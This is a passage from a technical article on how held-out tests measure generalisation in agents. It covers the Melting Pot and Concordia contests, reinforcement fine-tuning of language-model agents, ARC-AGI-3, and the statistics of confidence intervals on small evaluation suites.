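The winner's base chance is 0.837, so with no demands its predicted score is $0.837^7$, or 0.29. A demand for reciprocity halves that prediction, because the winner's reciprocity is only 0.416. Team 4's entry has a lower base chance, 0.811, but its reciprocity is 0.820, so the same demand does not lower its predicted score.

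The researchers found that higher-scoring entries had higher base chances, while some lower-scoring entries reciprocated more and followed conventions better. They suggest that the leading teams gained much of their advantage in scenarios that did not reward cooperation.

### Does the evidence support that conclusion?

The comparison of base chances is weak evidence, because $\rho$ largely measures how well an entry does overall. The labels are sparse, as the researchers acknowledge, so $\rho$ probably supplies most of the seven terms in a typical scenario. An entry that did well everywhere would have a high base chance even if it cooperated perfectly. A better test is whether an entry's abilities fall short of its own base chance. The winner's reciprocity clearly does, but its visitor ability, at 0.974, is higher than its base chance, so the model predicts a better score for it as a visitor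 than in a scenario with no demands.

The choice of labels also favours the conclusion. The researchers wanted labels that indicate difficulty, so they dropped any demand that was not associated with lower scores. Scenarios with none of the remaining demands are likely to be easier partly because of this selection. The researchers think the discarded labels might also represent real abilities, but they had too little data to include them.

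The substrates, which the model leaves out, are another possible explanation. In the public suite, bots that reciprocate appear only in Clean Up and the Prisoner's Dilemma. If the hidden suite was similar, an entry that played either game badly for any reason would appear to lack reciprocity. Trivedi and colleagues, whose earlier analysis included the substrates, rated this winning entry among the weakest in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The entry's rules for that game favoured the resources that stand for defection.

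Duplicate labels cause a similar problem. A low score for "teaching" could equally be a low score for sanctioning, because no scenario had one without the other. Some demands also appeared in very few scenarios, so their estimates have wide margins of error. The winner's teaching ability, for instance, is estimated at between 0.61 and 0.93. The bots' low returns are stronger evidence that leading entries neglected cooperation, because the returns don't depend on labels.

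For most entries, the model predicted held-out results better than the entry's average score did, but the test was easier than it may appear. The researchers averaged each scenario's 80 episodes in blocks of five, which gave 816 results for most entries, and randomly held out a fifth of these. The held-out results came from scenarios that also supplied training data, so the test mainly measured whether the model could predict more episodes of scenarios used in training. For several entries the model explained little of the variation in scores, and the researchers interpreted only the profiles of entries where it explained more than a quarter.

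The earlier analysis came closer to predicting unseen scenarios. It used one average per scenario and, three times, held out a tenth of these averages, or about five scenarios per entry. According to the *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report*, a measurement layout had a lower squared error than the entry's average score for seven of eight entries and the same error for the eighth. For the winning team's entry, the error fell from 0.048 to 0.032. This layout used the substrates and four other labels, so its success doesn't validate the seven abilities in the later layout.

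### Concordia: one agent for five kinds of story

Many of the same organisers ran a contest for language-model agents in 2024. It used Concordia, software in which agents describe their intended actions in text and a language model called the Game Master determines what happens. Each team wrote *scaffolding*, the code that controls what an agent remembers and which prompts it sends to its language model. Every entry used the same model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so that teams could not gain an advantage by paying for a better one.

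The call for entries, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Contest*, asked each team for a single agent that would play every scenario. The scenarios came from five substrates:

- In Reality Show, contestants talk to each other and then play short games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt.
- In Pub Coordination, friends want to meet in the same pub but prefer different ones, and a pub may unexpectedly be closed.
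- In Haggling, merchants bargain over the price of fruit.
- In Labor Collective Action, workers decide whether to strike. A large enough strike raises everyone's wages, but a worker who stays on the job keeps earning.
- In State Formation, the elders of two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders while trying to keep their own villagers' support.

During a two-month development phase, teams could submit an agent once a day and see its score on public scenarios. In the evaluation phase, the organisers tested the final agents of 25 teams on 14 held-out scenarios. The five substrates stayed the same, but the time and place of the story, the number of players and the background players changed. Some of the new background players were uncooperative, to test whether agents could cope when there was no opportunity to cooperate.

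### How the ranking changed

Returns were not comparable between scenarios, so the organisers ranked agents by Elo, a rating system from chess. An agent's rating falls when it loses to another agent and rises when it wins, and beating a highly rated opponent raises it more. The five best entries and a baseline called the rational agent then played each other in a *cross-play* tournament.

| Agent | Evaluation phase: rank of 26 (Elo) | Cross-play: rank of 6 (Elo) |
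|---|---|---|
| MegaMind | 1 (1588) | 6 (1433) |
| Fluffyagent | 2 (1577) | 2 (1538) |
| Super agent | 3 (1566) | 4 (1476) |
| Taehun's agent | 4 (1564) | 1 (1561) |
| Loss-aversion agent | 5 (1562) | 3 (1533) |
| Rational agent (baseline) | 16 (1477) | 5 (1459) |

MegaMind, which chose among several "expert" personalities to suit its opponents, fell from first to last. Taehun Cha, a doctoral student at Korea University, created the winning agent, which looked for common ground with the other players while also considering its own expected profit.

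The change at the top is not very surprising, because only 26 points separated the first five entries in the evaluation phase. Under the usual Elo formula, an agent with a 26-point lead should win about 54% of the time, so small differences could easily have changed their order. Cha's agent led MegaMind by 128 points in cross-play, which corresponds to a win rate of about 68%. Ratings from the two stages can't be compared directly because the pool of agents was different.

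The rankings also depend on the method used. The organisers repeated both rankings with methods that treat each result as a vote. All of these still put Cha's agent first in cross-play, but they placed MegaMind fourth and the baseline last. In the evaluation phase, they placed Cha's agent anywhere from second to thirteenth. The agent's cross-play win shows only that it did well among these particular finalists.

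The lead over the baseline was also smaller than it appears from the ranking. *Concordia Contest*, the Cooperative AI Foundation's announcement of the results, reports that 15 entries beat the strongest baseline. But when the organisers used a statistical model to account for differences between scenarios, only five agents were clearly better than the rational agent.

Several entrants reported that their agents scored much higher on the development scenarios than in the final evaluation. The organisers suggest that the agents may have overfitted the public scenarios, but they give no figures for the drop. The uncooperative players may also have made the final scenarios harder, and some entrants complained that the organisers had changed the evaluation model partway through the contest. Running the final agents and a baseline not tuned to either set of scenarios on both sets, with the same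 model, would help separate these explanations.

### Persuasion and enforcing norms

The average agent scored 0.426 on a scale from the lowest to the highest score theoretically possible in each scenario. Before the contest, the organisers labelled the skills they expected the substrates to require. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* reports that scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower where agents needed to persuade others, follow conventions, negotiate, coordinate or discourage antisocial behaviour.

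A measurement layout gave similar results. Persuasion was the main ability that distinguished the best agents from the rational agent, while the lowest-scoring agents were weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour. In Labor Collective Action, for example, an agent might support a strike but fail to persuade enough colleagues to join, or do nothing about those who keep working.

Labelling the scenarios in advance was an improvement because the results could not influence the labels. But five substrates are too few to separate the effects of eight skills. The organisers list persuasion as a requirement of every substrate except Haggling, so persuasion's apparent effect may partly reflect other differences between Haggling and the other four. They list discouraging antisocial behaviour only for Reality Show and Labor Collective Action, and following conventions only for Reality Show. If a substrate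 is difficult for some other reason, such as a long or confusing story, agents would appear weak at every skill listed for it.

The language model itself also caused failures. Agents sometimes lost track of their goals, or their actions did not match what they had said. All the results come from one small model released in 2024, so they are poor evidence about the social skills of today's much stronger models.

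### What each contest hid

| | Melting Pot, 2023 | Concordia, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | A population for each of four substrates | One agent for all five substrates |
| Same in public and hidden scenarios | Map, objects, rules and controls | The five kinds of social problem |
| Changed in hidden scenarios | Bots, and their number relative to focal agents | Background players, number of players, time and place |
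| Scores on hidden scenarios before final submission | Yes, on 12 of 51 | No |

A high Melting Pot score means that a population built for four known games earned high rewards among new mixtures of bots. These bots came from the same design process as the public ones. The score doesn't measure whether the bots benefited from the focal agents' presence, and it isn't evidence that learning works better than handwritten rules, since a team could use either. Someone who needed agents for exactly these games might reasonably choose the winner if the other players' welfare didn't matter.

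Concordia's design made it harder to write a fixed routine for each game. A Melting Pot agent could count on finding the orchard's west wall in every episode, whereas a Concordia agent had to work out its situation from a new story. A good Concordia score is therefore evidence of somewhat broader adaptability, but it is hard to tell what an agent had adapted to, because there were only 14 hidden scenarios and several things changed at once. The same five problems also returned in the final, so an agent could have specialised in haggling or strikes. A hidden substrate would have been needed to test whether its social skills carried over to a new kind of problem, and neither contest had one.

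## Language-model agents: unseen tasks and unseen environments

The Concordia contest tested agents on new stories but not on new kinds of problems. With language models, evaluators can also hold out whole environments. A Melting Pot agent is usually tied to one substrate, but a language model can at least attempt any text-based environment, so a model trained to shop online can also try a household task.

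### Fine-tuning a model that has already read widely

*Reinforcement fine-tuning* starts from a language model that has already learned from a huge body of text, a stage called *pretraining*. The model receives a task, writes some reasoning and an action, reads the environment's reply, and continues until it finishes or runs out of turns. A program scores the attempt, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. With GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common algorithm for this, the model makes several attempts at each task. The algorithm then compares each attempt's reward $R_i$ with those of the whole group:

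$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}.$$

Training makes attempts with a positive $A_i$ more likely and the rest less likely. If two of eight attempts earn 1 and the others earn 0, $A_i$ is 1.73 for each success and −0.58 for each failure. If all eight fail, the rewards don't differ, so the model learns nothing from the task.

Pretraining makes it harder to establish that a test is unseen. Someone who trains a maze agent from scratch can list every level used in training. A language model's pretraining text is far too large to check this way, and it may contain a benchmark's tasks, their solutions or discussions of them, a problem called *contamination*. The popular test environments ALFWorld (2020) and WebShop (2022) predate the Qwen2.5 models (2024) that researchers have fine-tuned in them. A model may therefore have seen a task during pretraining even if the task was held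 out of fine-tuning.

Contamination can inflate a model's score, but it matters less when researchers measure the gain from fine-tuning, because the model's pretraining is the same before and after. Fine-tuning might still teach the model to make better use of something it had memorised.

### Harder tasks and other environments

Tests of these agents usually hold out tasks within a single environment. For ALFWorld, *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (2026) uses 140 "in-distribution" and 134 "out-of-distribution" tasks. Both sets come from the same simulated household environment as the 3,553 training tasks.

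Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, tested new tasks and new environments separately. They used five environments:

- In WebShop, the agent finds and buys a product that fits a description.
- In SearchQA, it answers questions with the help of a search engine.
- In TextCraft, it makes items from the game Minecraft.
- In ALFWorld, it does household tasks such as heating or cleaning an object.
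- In BabyAI, it moves through a grid world to follow instructions such as "go to the yellow ball".

They fine-tuned two models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In the first experiment, they sorted the tasks in each environment into easy and hard ones by how well the 7B model did on them before fine-tuning. Training on easy WebShop tasks alone raised the 7B model's score on hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5. Training on the hard tasks themselves raised it only slightly higher, to 81.4.

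The 7B model's starting score may be a little too low, because its own failures determined which tasks counted as hard. But the 3B model, which played no part in the sorting, gained 64.7 points, so the sorting can't explain the result. A plausible explanation is that both models mainly lacked practice at using the shop, which easy and hard tasks both provide. Easy tasks helped less in SearchQA, where the agent also needs knowledge of the world. The 7B model's score on hard SearchQA questions rose from 10.4 to 21.1 after training on easy questions and to 27.0 after training on hard ones.

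In the second experiment, Xi and colleagues trained each model in one environment and tested it in all five. Training on ALFWorld raised the 3B model's ALFWorld score by 78.62 points, from 13.19 to 91.81, but raised its scores in the other four environments by an average of only 4.91 points.

The gains of 60.1 and 4.91 points come from different models and training environments, so they are not directly comparable. WebShop allows a fairer comparison. The 7B model gained 60.1 points on hard WebShop tasks after training on easy ones, but an average of only 4.75 points in the other four environments after training on all the WebShop tasks.

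The table shows how many points the 7B model gained or lost in each test environment. The bold figures are for the environment it trained in.

| Trained on | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | **+57.9** | +2.1 | +7.1 | −2.4 | +12.2 |
| SearchQA | +18.5 | **+14.9** | +1.6 | −9.8 | +13.3 |
| TextCraft | +9.7 | +1.0 | **+47.3** | +4.9 | +11.0 |
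| ALFWorld | +5.7 | −1.6 | +2.5 | **+65.4** | +5.9 |
| BabyAI | −18.3 | −1.8 | +5.6 | +1.6 | **+21.8** |

In all five environments, the agent writes its reasoning and then an action, a format known as ReAct, and receives a text reply. An environment is therefore not entirely new to an agent that has trained in one of the others. Training in any of the other four environments improved the BabyAI score, and practice with the shared format may explain some of the improvement.

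SearchQA and WebShop both require the agent to search, and training on SearchQA raised the WebShop score by more than it raised the SearchQA score. In one example, the original model pasted the whole shopping instruction into the search bar, while the model trained on SearchQA searched for the key details.

The environments also differ in their commands and feedback. WebShop has two commands, search and click, while ALFWorld has thirteen. ALFWorld returns "Nothing happens." for every invalid command, without indicating what went wrong. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step. Xi and colleagues think the 7B model came to depend on this list, which would explain why its WebShop score fell by 18.3 points after BabyAI training. But the 3B model's WebShop score rose by 13.1 points after training with the same list. Training on BabyAI without the list would directly test their explanation.

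The order of training environments can matter too. The 7B model scored 40.63 on TextCraft, which it had never trained on, after training on BabyAI and then SearchQA, but 25.00 when the order was reversed. Xi and colleagues don't report how much scores vary between training runs, so some of this difference could be due to chance.

### Training on the test set

If a model trained on the training tasks does as well as one trained on the test tasks themselves, it is fair to ask whether holding out the test tasks served any purpose. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* makes this comparison on benchmarks of single questions, which don't involve acting in an environment. Its *oracle performance gap* is

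$$\text{OPG} = \frac{P(M_{\text{test}}, D_{\text{test}}) - P(M_{\text{train}}, D_{\text{test}})}{P(M_{\text{test}}, D_{\text{test}})},$$

where $P(M, D)$ is the accuracy of model $M$ on the questions in $D$. $M_{\text{train}}$ trained on the training questions, and the "oracle" $M_{\text{test}}$ trained on the test questions. Both models answer the same test questions, so an easy test set can't shrink this gap in the way it can shrink the ordinary generalisation gap.

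The next table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. MATH, GSM8K and DeepScaler are sets of mathematics problems, and HeadQA consists of questions from Spanish medical exams. The last column gives the gap for supervised fine-tuning.

| Benchmark | Before fine-tuning | RL on training questions | RL on test questions | Gap, RL | Gap, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.80% | 74.04% | 74.00% | −0.05% | 34.58% |
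| GSM8K | 88.40% | 91.72% | 91.87% | 0.16% | 4.66% |
| DeepScaler | 35.70% | 42.36% | 42.64% | 0.66% | 36.04% |
| HeadQA | 52.24% | 75.20% | 75.60% | 0.53% | 32.01% |

The small gaps are consistent with the paper's view that the test questions are too similar to the training questions to be a useful test, but they could have another cause. Supervised fine-tuning shows the model the answers, whereas reinforcement fine-tuning only rewards answers the model finds itself, so a model learns almost nothing from training on a test question it never solves. After reinforcement learning on the MATH test questions, the 7B model still got 26% of them wrong. Training on them may have given it little advantage, however different they were from the training questions.

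The comparison with supervised fine-tuning is inconclusive, because the fine-tuning seems to have damaged the models. On every benchmark, both the 3B and the 7B model scored lower after supervised training on the training questions than before. On MATH, the 7B model fell from 68.80% to 42.00%. Even after supervised training on the test questions, it scored only 64.20%.

The paper also reports that the gap stays small when models train on only part of the training set, but some of its figures don't fit this. The 3B model scored 82.95% after training on 10% of the GSM8K training questions, no better than before training, and 87.04% after training on all of them. The model trained on the test questions scored 87.98%, so the gap at 10% is 5.7%. The test set clearly distinguished a model that had learned from one that had not, so it is still informative even though the gap is near zero with the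 full training set.

The researchers also argue that contamination doesn't explain the similar performance before and after training on the test set, because fine-tuning clearly improved the models. This doesn't follow, since a model could have seen the questions in pretraining and still improve with fine-tuning. The two models compared also had the same pretraining, so if that included the test questions, training on them again might add little.

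An ordinary test score can still support a claim about more questions of the same kind. Two further experiments suggest how limited that claim is. In the first, the researchers trained models on 2,000 closely related problems and tested them on five sets of 80 problems, each less similar to the training problems than the last. The 7B model gained 7.25 percentage points on the most similar set and lost 2.50 on the least similar. That loss amounts to only two problems, but the gain shrank steadily from one set to the next.

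In the second experiment, the researchers rewrote problems to include false rules. One problem defined average speed as time divided by distance, but the model still used the usual formula. The 7B model's accuracy was 74.80% on ordinary problems and 41.20% on the altered ones. The paper doesn't give the original model's accuracy on the altered problems, so the results don't show whether fine-tuning made models more or less likely to ignore the new rules.

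### Testing an agent that keeps learning

Some agents learn from experience without fine-tuning, by adding to a store of written lessons, skills or instructions that they consult in later tasks. If this store can change during a test, the test tasks become training tasks. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by freezing the store at successive checkpoints and running the agent on the same held-out tasks each time. These included 134 ALFWorld tasks and 100 customer-service tasks from the τ²-Bench-Verified benchmark.

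The researchers deliberately made learning hard. Each agent began with an empty store and worked through tasks that its model had failed in all three previous attempts. The agent could update the store only after a failure, and nobody told it whether it had failed or why. After each update, it could retry the tasks it had just failed.

The agents solved some of the failed tasks on the second try, but their scores on the held-out tasks improved little and sometimes fell. Extending the ALFWorld experiment to 800 tasks did not change this pattern. With one method of updating skills, Qwen3.5-27B solved more of its failed ALFWorld tasks on the second try than Qwen3.5-4B did, but its held-out score fell. An evaluator who looked only at the retries would have concluded that the agent was getting better at ALFWorld.

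Many of the lessons were wrong. Zhao and colleagues checked the updates from one Qwen3.5-27B agent on ALFWorld and found that 46.5% gave the wrong cause for a failure. When they kept only lessons they had verified, agents did somewhat better on the failed tasks in all five combinations of agent and benchmark, but in four of the five, final held-out scores were still no better than with no lessons. The correct lessons were often too closely tied to the steps of the original task.

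Held-out scores improved more when agents learned from successful attempts than from failed ones, but the successes came from different tasks, which the model had solved three times out of three. The held-out ALFWorld and customer-service tasks were not selected for difficulty, so lessons from easier tasks may have suited them better. Comparing lessons from successful and failed attempts at the same tasks would separate the effect of success from that of task difficulty.

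### ARC-AGI-3: hidden games with unknown rules

In ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation holds out whole games and keeps most of them secret. The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a set of legal actions, and must work out the rules and the goal by playing. Each game has several levels that combine its rules in increasingly difficult ways, so an agent can learn from the early levels but has to start again with the next game.

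The score depends on how efficiently the agent plays. If a typical person needs $h$ actions to complete a level and the agent needs $a$, the agent scores

$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2,$$

so an agent that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25%. The score for one level can't exceed 115%, and later levels carry more weight. In ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, the organisers report that at least two of about ten members of the public completed each game.

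*Schema* (2026) reports 25 public games and 110 hidden games, with the hidden games split equally between a semi-private set and a private set. The organisers use the semi-private set to test commercial models over the internet and the private set for a competition. The table gives recent high scores on each set. The public score dates from July 2026, and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports the others from the results announced on December 4.

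| Set | Games | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 25 | Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 with the Schema software | 98.98% |
| Semi-private | 55 | GPT-6.2 Astra, provider adapter | 100% |
| Semi-private | 55 | Claude Fable 5.2, standard set-up | 81.2% |
| Private | 55 | Tufa Labs, competition winner | 72.56% |

The score differences between sets can't be treated as generalisation gaps, because the test conditions also differ. Competition entries run offline on one graphics processor for at most nine hours, according to *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), while systems tested on the public games can use the largest commercial models without such limits. Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that when a game scored below 80, they reran it with a different model and kept the higher score, which raised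 the public score.

A single model's results on two sets make a better comparison. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games and 7.78% on the semi-private ones. But *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the benchmark's technical report, describes the hidden games as much harder and intentionally different from the public ones. The lower score may therefore reflect greater difficulty, less familiarity or both.

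The software around a model, or *harness*, can affect its score more than which set of games it plays. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The provider adapter also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores at maximum reasoning effort of 62.7% with the standard harness and 98.6% with the adapter. The model and the hidden games were the same, so most of the shortfall with the standard harness came from losing track of earlier work, not from an inability to learn unfamiliar games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes an earlier model's improvement to the same two changes.

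ARC Prize says the games can't be memorised because there is a hidden set. That is true of individual games as long as they stay secret, although testing a commercial model over the internet carries a small risk of a leak. Developers can still train models on the public games or on new games of the same type. A score of 100% is strong evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra, with the adapter, can work out unfamiliar games of this kind about as efficiently as a typical person, but weaker evidence about environments other than turn-based games on coloured grids.

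### Where to make the split

For a language-model agent, a held-out test supports different claims depending on what the evaluator holds out.

| Claim | What to hold out |
|---|---|
| The agent can do more tasks like those in training | Tasks chosen at random from the same environment |
| The agent can do harder tasks | The hardest tasks in the environment |
| The agent can work in unfamiliar environments | Whole environments, with their own commands and feedback |
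| The agent's accumulated lessons carry over to new tasks | Tasks it has never learned from, with its store of lessons frozen |
| The result doesn't depend on having met the test in pretraining | Tasks that were unpublished when the model trained |

A harder split does not always test everything an easier one does. An unfamiliar environment may contain only easy tasks, so success there would not show that an agent can handle hard ones. A test on a held-out environment can also be contaminated if that environment has been public for years.

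Evaluators also have to decide what counts as a different environment. WebShop and SearchQA have different goals and commands, but both reward good search queries, so holding out one while training on the other doesn't test whether an agent can work without a search engine. To test that, an evaluator would have to leave both out of training or use an environment such as ALFWorld, where the 7B model's score fell by 9.8 points after training on SearchQA.

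## How much a small held-out suite can show

A score can be imprecise even when the held-out scenarios are carefully chosen. Researchers judged curricula on eight or twelve mazes, the Concordia contest had 14 hidden scenarios, and the Melting Pot contest had 51. Scores from suites this small depend partly on luck in the test episodes, luck in training, and which scenarios the designers happened to pick. Running more episodes is usually easy, but it reduces only the first kind of error. More training runs reduce the second, and more scenarios reduce the third.

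### Episodes and levels

The first case is a single trained policy, so luck in training plays no part. An evaluator draws $n$ levels at random from a generator and runs the policy for $m$ episodes on each. On level $i$ the policy has a true success rate $p_i$. Across all the generator's levels, these rates have mean $\mu$, which the evaluator wants to know, and standard deviation $\tau$.

The success rate the evaluator observes on one level can differ from $\mu$ for two reasons. The level may be easier or harder than average, which contributes a variance of $\tau^2$. The $m$ episodes also give only an estimate of $p_i$, which contributes $p_i(1-p_i)/m$, as with $m$ tosses of a biased coin. The levels are independent draws, so averaging over $n$ of them divides the total by $n$:

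$$\text{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\tau^2}{n} + \frac{E[p(1-p)]}{nm}.$$

Running more episodes per level shrinks only the second term. Suppose the policy has a success rate of 0.25 on half of the generator's levels and 0.95 on the other half. Then $\mu$ is 0.6, $\tau$ is 0.35 and $E[p(1-p)]$ is 0.1175. The table gives the standard error, the square root of the variance.

| Levels | Episodes per level | Total episodes | Standard error |
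|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 8 | 0.173 |
| 8 | 10 | 80 | 0.130 |
| 8 | 1,000 | 8,000 | 0.124 |
| 80 | 1 | 80 | 0.055 |
| 200 | 10 | 2,000 | 0.026 |

With eight levels, going from 10 episodes per level to 1,000 hardly reduces the standard error. Running the original 80 episodes on 80 levels instead, one per level, cuts it by more than half.

If the standard deviation of success rates across levels, $\tau$, is 0.35, eight levels give a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.29, even with unlimited episodes. An observed success rate of 0.60 is then compatible with anything from 0.31 to 0.89. (The usual multiplier of 1.96 rises to 2.36 here because the evaluator has to estimate $\tau$ from the same eight levels.) With 200 levels, the interval is about ±0.05. $\tau$ can be higher than this. A policy that always solves 60% of levels and never solves the rest has a $\tau$ of 0.49, and trained policies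 often behave roughly like this on fixed mazes.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives the same split for tests of language models, treating the questions as random draws from a much larger imaginary set. If the model's chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, asking each question six times removes five-ninths of the variance, and asking more times can remove at most two-thirds.

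### Passing every level

A perfect score needs separate treatment, because the observed results don't vary and the usual formula gives an error of zero. Let $q$ be the share of all possible levels that the policy would fail. The chance that it passes $n$ randomly drawn levels is $(1-q)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives a one-sided 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

$$q_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

For eight levels the bound is 31%, so a policy that fails almost a third of all levels could still have a perfect record. For 51 levels, the number of scenarios in the Melting Pot final, the bound is about 6%. To show that its failure rate is below 1%, a policy must pass 299 levels in a row.

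Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested several ways of calculating intervals from few results. They simulated tests with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, where they knew the true success rate, and counted how often each method's interval contained that rate. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies the usual 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the average, when samples are large. Even with 100 questions, this interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed results, also did badly.

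Wilson's interval and a simple Bayesian interval did much better. The older, exact Clopper–Pearson interval is safe but tends to be wider than necessary. The next table shows all four intervals for a policy that plays one episode on each of eight random levels.

| Method | 95% interval after 7 successes | 95% interval after 8 successes |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar (CLT) | 0.65 to 1.10 | 1.00 to 1.00 |
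| Wilson | 0.53 to 0.98 | 0.68 to 1.00 |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.52 to 0.97 | 0.66 to 1.00 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.47 to 1.00 | 0.63 to 1.00 |

The familiar method gives an impossible success rate of 110% in one case and complete certainty in the other. The other three methods differ much less from each other. Miller recommends the familiar method for tests with many questions, and Bowyer and colleagues agree that it works with thousands.

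All these intervals assume that the levels are a random sample, which isn't true of hand-designed mazes. The calculation is still a useful warning, because eight hand-designed mazes seldom provide more information about other mazes than eight random ones would.

### What error bars over training runs leave out

Most reinforcement learning papers that report error bars calculate them over training runs. Suppose researchers train $R$ policies with the same algorithm and test them all on the same $n$ levels. The variance of the overall average has four parts:

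$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{level}}^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{both}}^2}{Rn} + \frac{E[p(1-p)]}{Rnm}.$$

Scores on a held-out suite vary for four reasons. Some runs are better or worse on every level, some levels are easier or harder for every run, some runs suit particular levels, and luck affects individual episodes. An error bar over runs covers all of these except the differences in level difficulty, because an easy level raises every run's score equally and so doesn't make the runs differ.

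In an extreme case, ten training runs might all solve the same six of eight mazes and fail on the other two. The average is 0.75 with a standard error of zero, and another ten runs would probably give the same result. But if the eight mazes were drawn at random, the exact 95% interval for the success rate on new mazes would be 0.35 to 0.97, and more training runs wouldn't narrow it.

Error bars over runs are enough when the suite includes every scenario of interest. For example, an operator who will use a robot in only eight buildings can test it in all eight. If the operator instead has 40 buildings and tests in 20 chosen at random, the variance due to the choice of buildings is roughly half what the ordinary formula gives, because half of the buildings of interest have already been tested.

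Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, aimed to measure performance on the suite itself. They studied Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 Atari games in which an agent gets only two to three hours of play per game. Most earlier papers had used three or five training runs. Agarwal and colleagues ran five algorithms 100 times each, then drew smaller groups from these runs to see how much the published figures could have varied by chance.

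"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" found that the usual summary, the median score across games, needed about 50 to 100 runs to become reliable. One check compared an algorithm with an artificially improved copy of itself. Using the median, it took 25 runs to establish a 25% improvement and 100 runs to establish a 10% one. Small samples also biased the median. For an algorithm called SPR, the expected median differed by 0.03 between five runs and 100 runs, which was more than a third of SPR's average lead over a rival.

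Their remedy for small numbers of runs is the *interquartile mean*: pool the scores from all runs and games, discard the lowest and highest quarters, and average the rest. They calculate its interval with a *stratified bootstrap*:

1. For each game, draw as many runs as there were originally, with replacement, so some runs appear twice and others not at all.
2. Calculate the interquartile mean of the resulting scores.
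3. Repeat this thousands of times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the values.

These intervals were about the right width with ten runs per game but too narrow with three. They also keep the list of games fixed, so they don't account for the choice of games. An evaluator could resample the levels as well as the runs, but with only eight levels the resulting intervals would have the weaknesses that Bowyer and colleagues found in bootstraps on small samples.

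The interquartile mean can hide failures. An algorithm that scores zero on three of Procgen's sixteen games can get the same value as one that does moderately badly on those three, because all those scores fall in the lowest quarter, which the mean discards. A measure such as CVaR, which focuses on the worst levels, is a sensible addition.

Agarwal and colleagues also reanalysed Procgen results with ten runs per game. They estimated the chance that one method would beat another on a randomly chosen game, rather than comparing averages. For several published improvements, this chance was only 50% to 70%. UCB-DrAC had only a 40% to 50% chance of beating PLR, although researchers had claimed that UCB-DrAC was better.

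### An uncertain average and an unreliable algorithm

An error bar on an average also doesn't show how much individual policies differ. The standard error shrinks towards zero as researchers add runs, even if the policies vary as much as before. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) ran PPO and another common algorithm, SAC, 100 times each on 59 simulated control tasks. A normality test found significant departures from a bell curve in about 68% of the results, many of which were lopsided or had two separate peaks.

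About 30% of PPO's runs failed on a task where the agent swings up a pendulum. The usual graph, which shows the average and one standard deviation either side, would not have shown these failures because they lay outside that range. Small experiments can miss such failures entirely. If 30% of runs fail, the chance of seeing no failures is 34% with three runs and 17% with five.

Tanaka and Mahmood suggest reporting the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the runs' scores, as a percentage of the possible range. Over 21 tasks on which every algorithm had some successful runs, this distance averaged 29% for PPO and 12% for TD-MPC, which plans with a learned model. They acknowledge that estimating extreme percentiles takes many runs. With five runs, the simplest way to report the spread accurately is to show all five scores.

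Their tasks were not held-out scenarios, but the distinction applies to any suite. Someone comparing learning algorithms may care mainly about the average, but someone who will train and use a single policy needs to know how bad one run can be.

### Levels that come in families

The formula for $n$ levels assumes that they are independent, but levels that share a source tend to be easy or hard together. Suppose a suite has $k$ families with $g$ levels each, so that $n = kg$. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of one level's score and $\rho$ the correlation between two levels in the same family. Each family contributes $g$ variances and $g(g-1)$ covariances to the variance of the total, and dividing by $n^2$ gives

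$$\text{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1 + (g-1)\rho\right].$$

Survey statisticians call the factor in brackets the *design effect*. Dividing $n$ by it gives the number of independent levels that would provide the same precision.

The structured quadruped suite has 1,792 terrains in seven families of 256. If the correlation within a family were 0.3, the design effect would be $1 + 255 \times 0.3 = 77.5$, and the suite would carry as much information as about 23 independent terrains. Adding families would help much more than adding terrains to the existing seven, because at this correlation seven families can never be equivalent to more than $7/0.3$, or about 23.3, independent terrains. The correlation of 0.3 is only an illustration, and with 0.05 the suite would be equivalent to about 130 terrains. This correction doesn't apply if someone cares about exactly these seven families,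 because the differences between them are then not sampling error.

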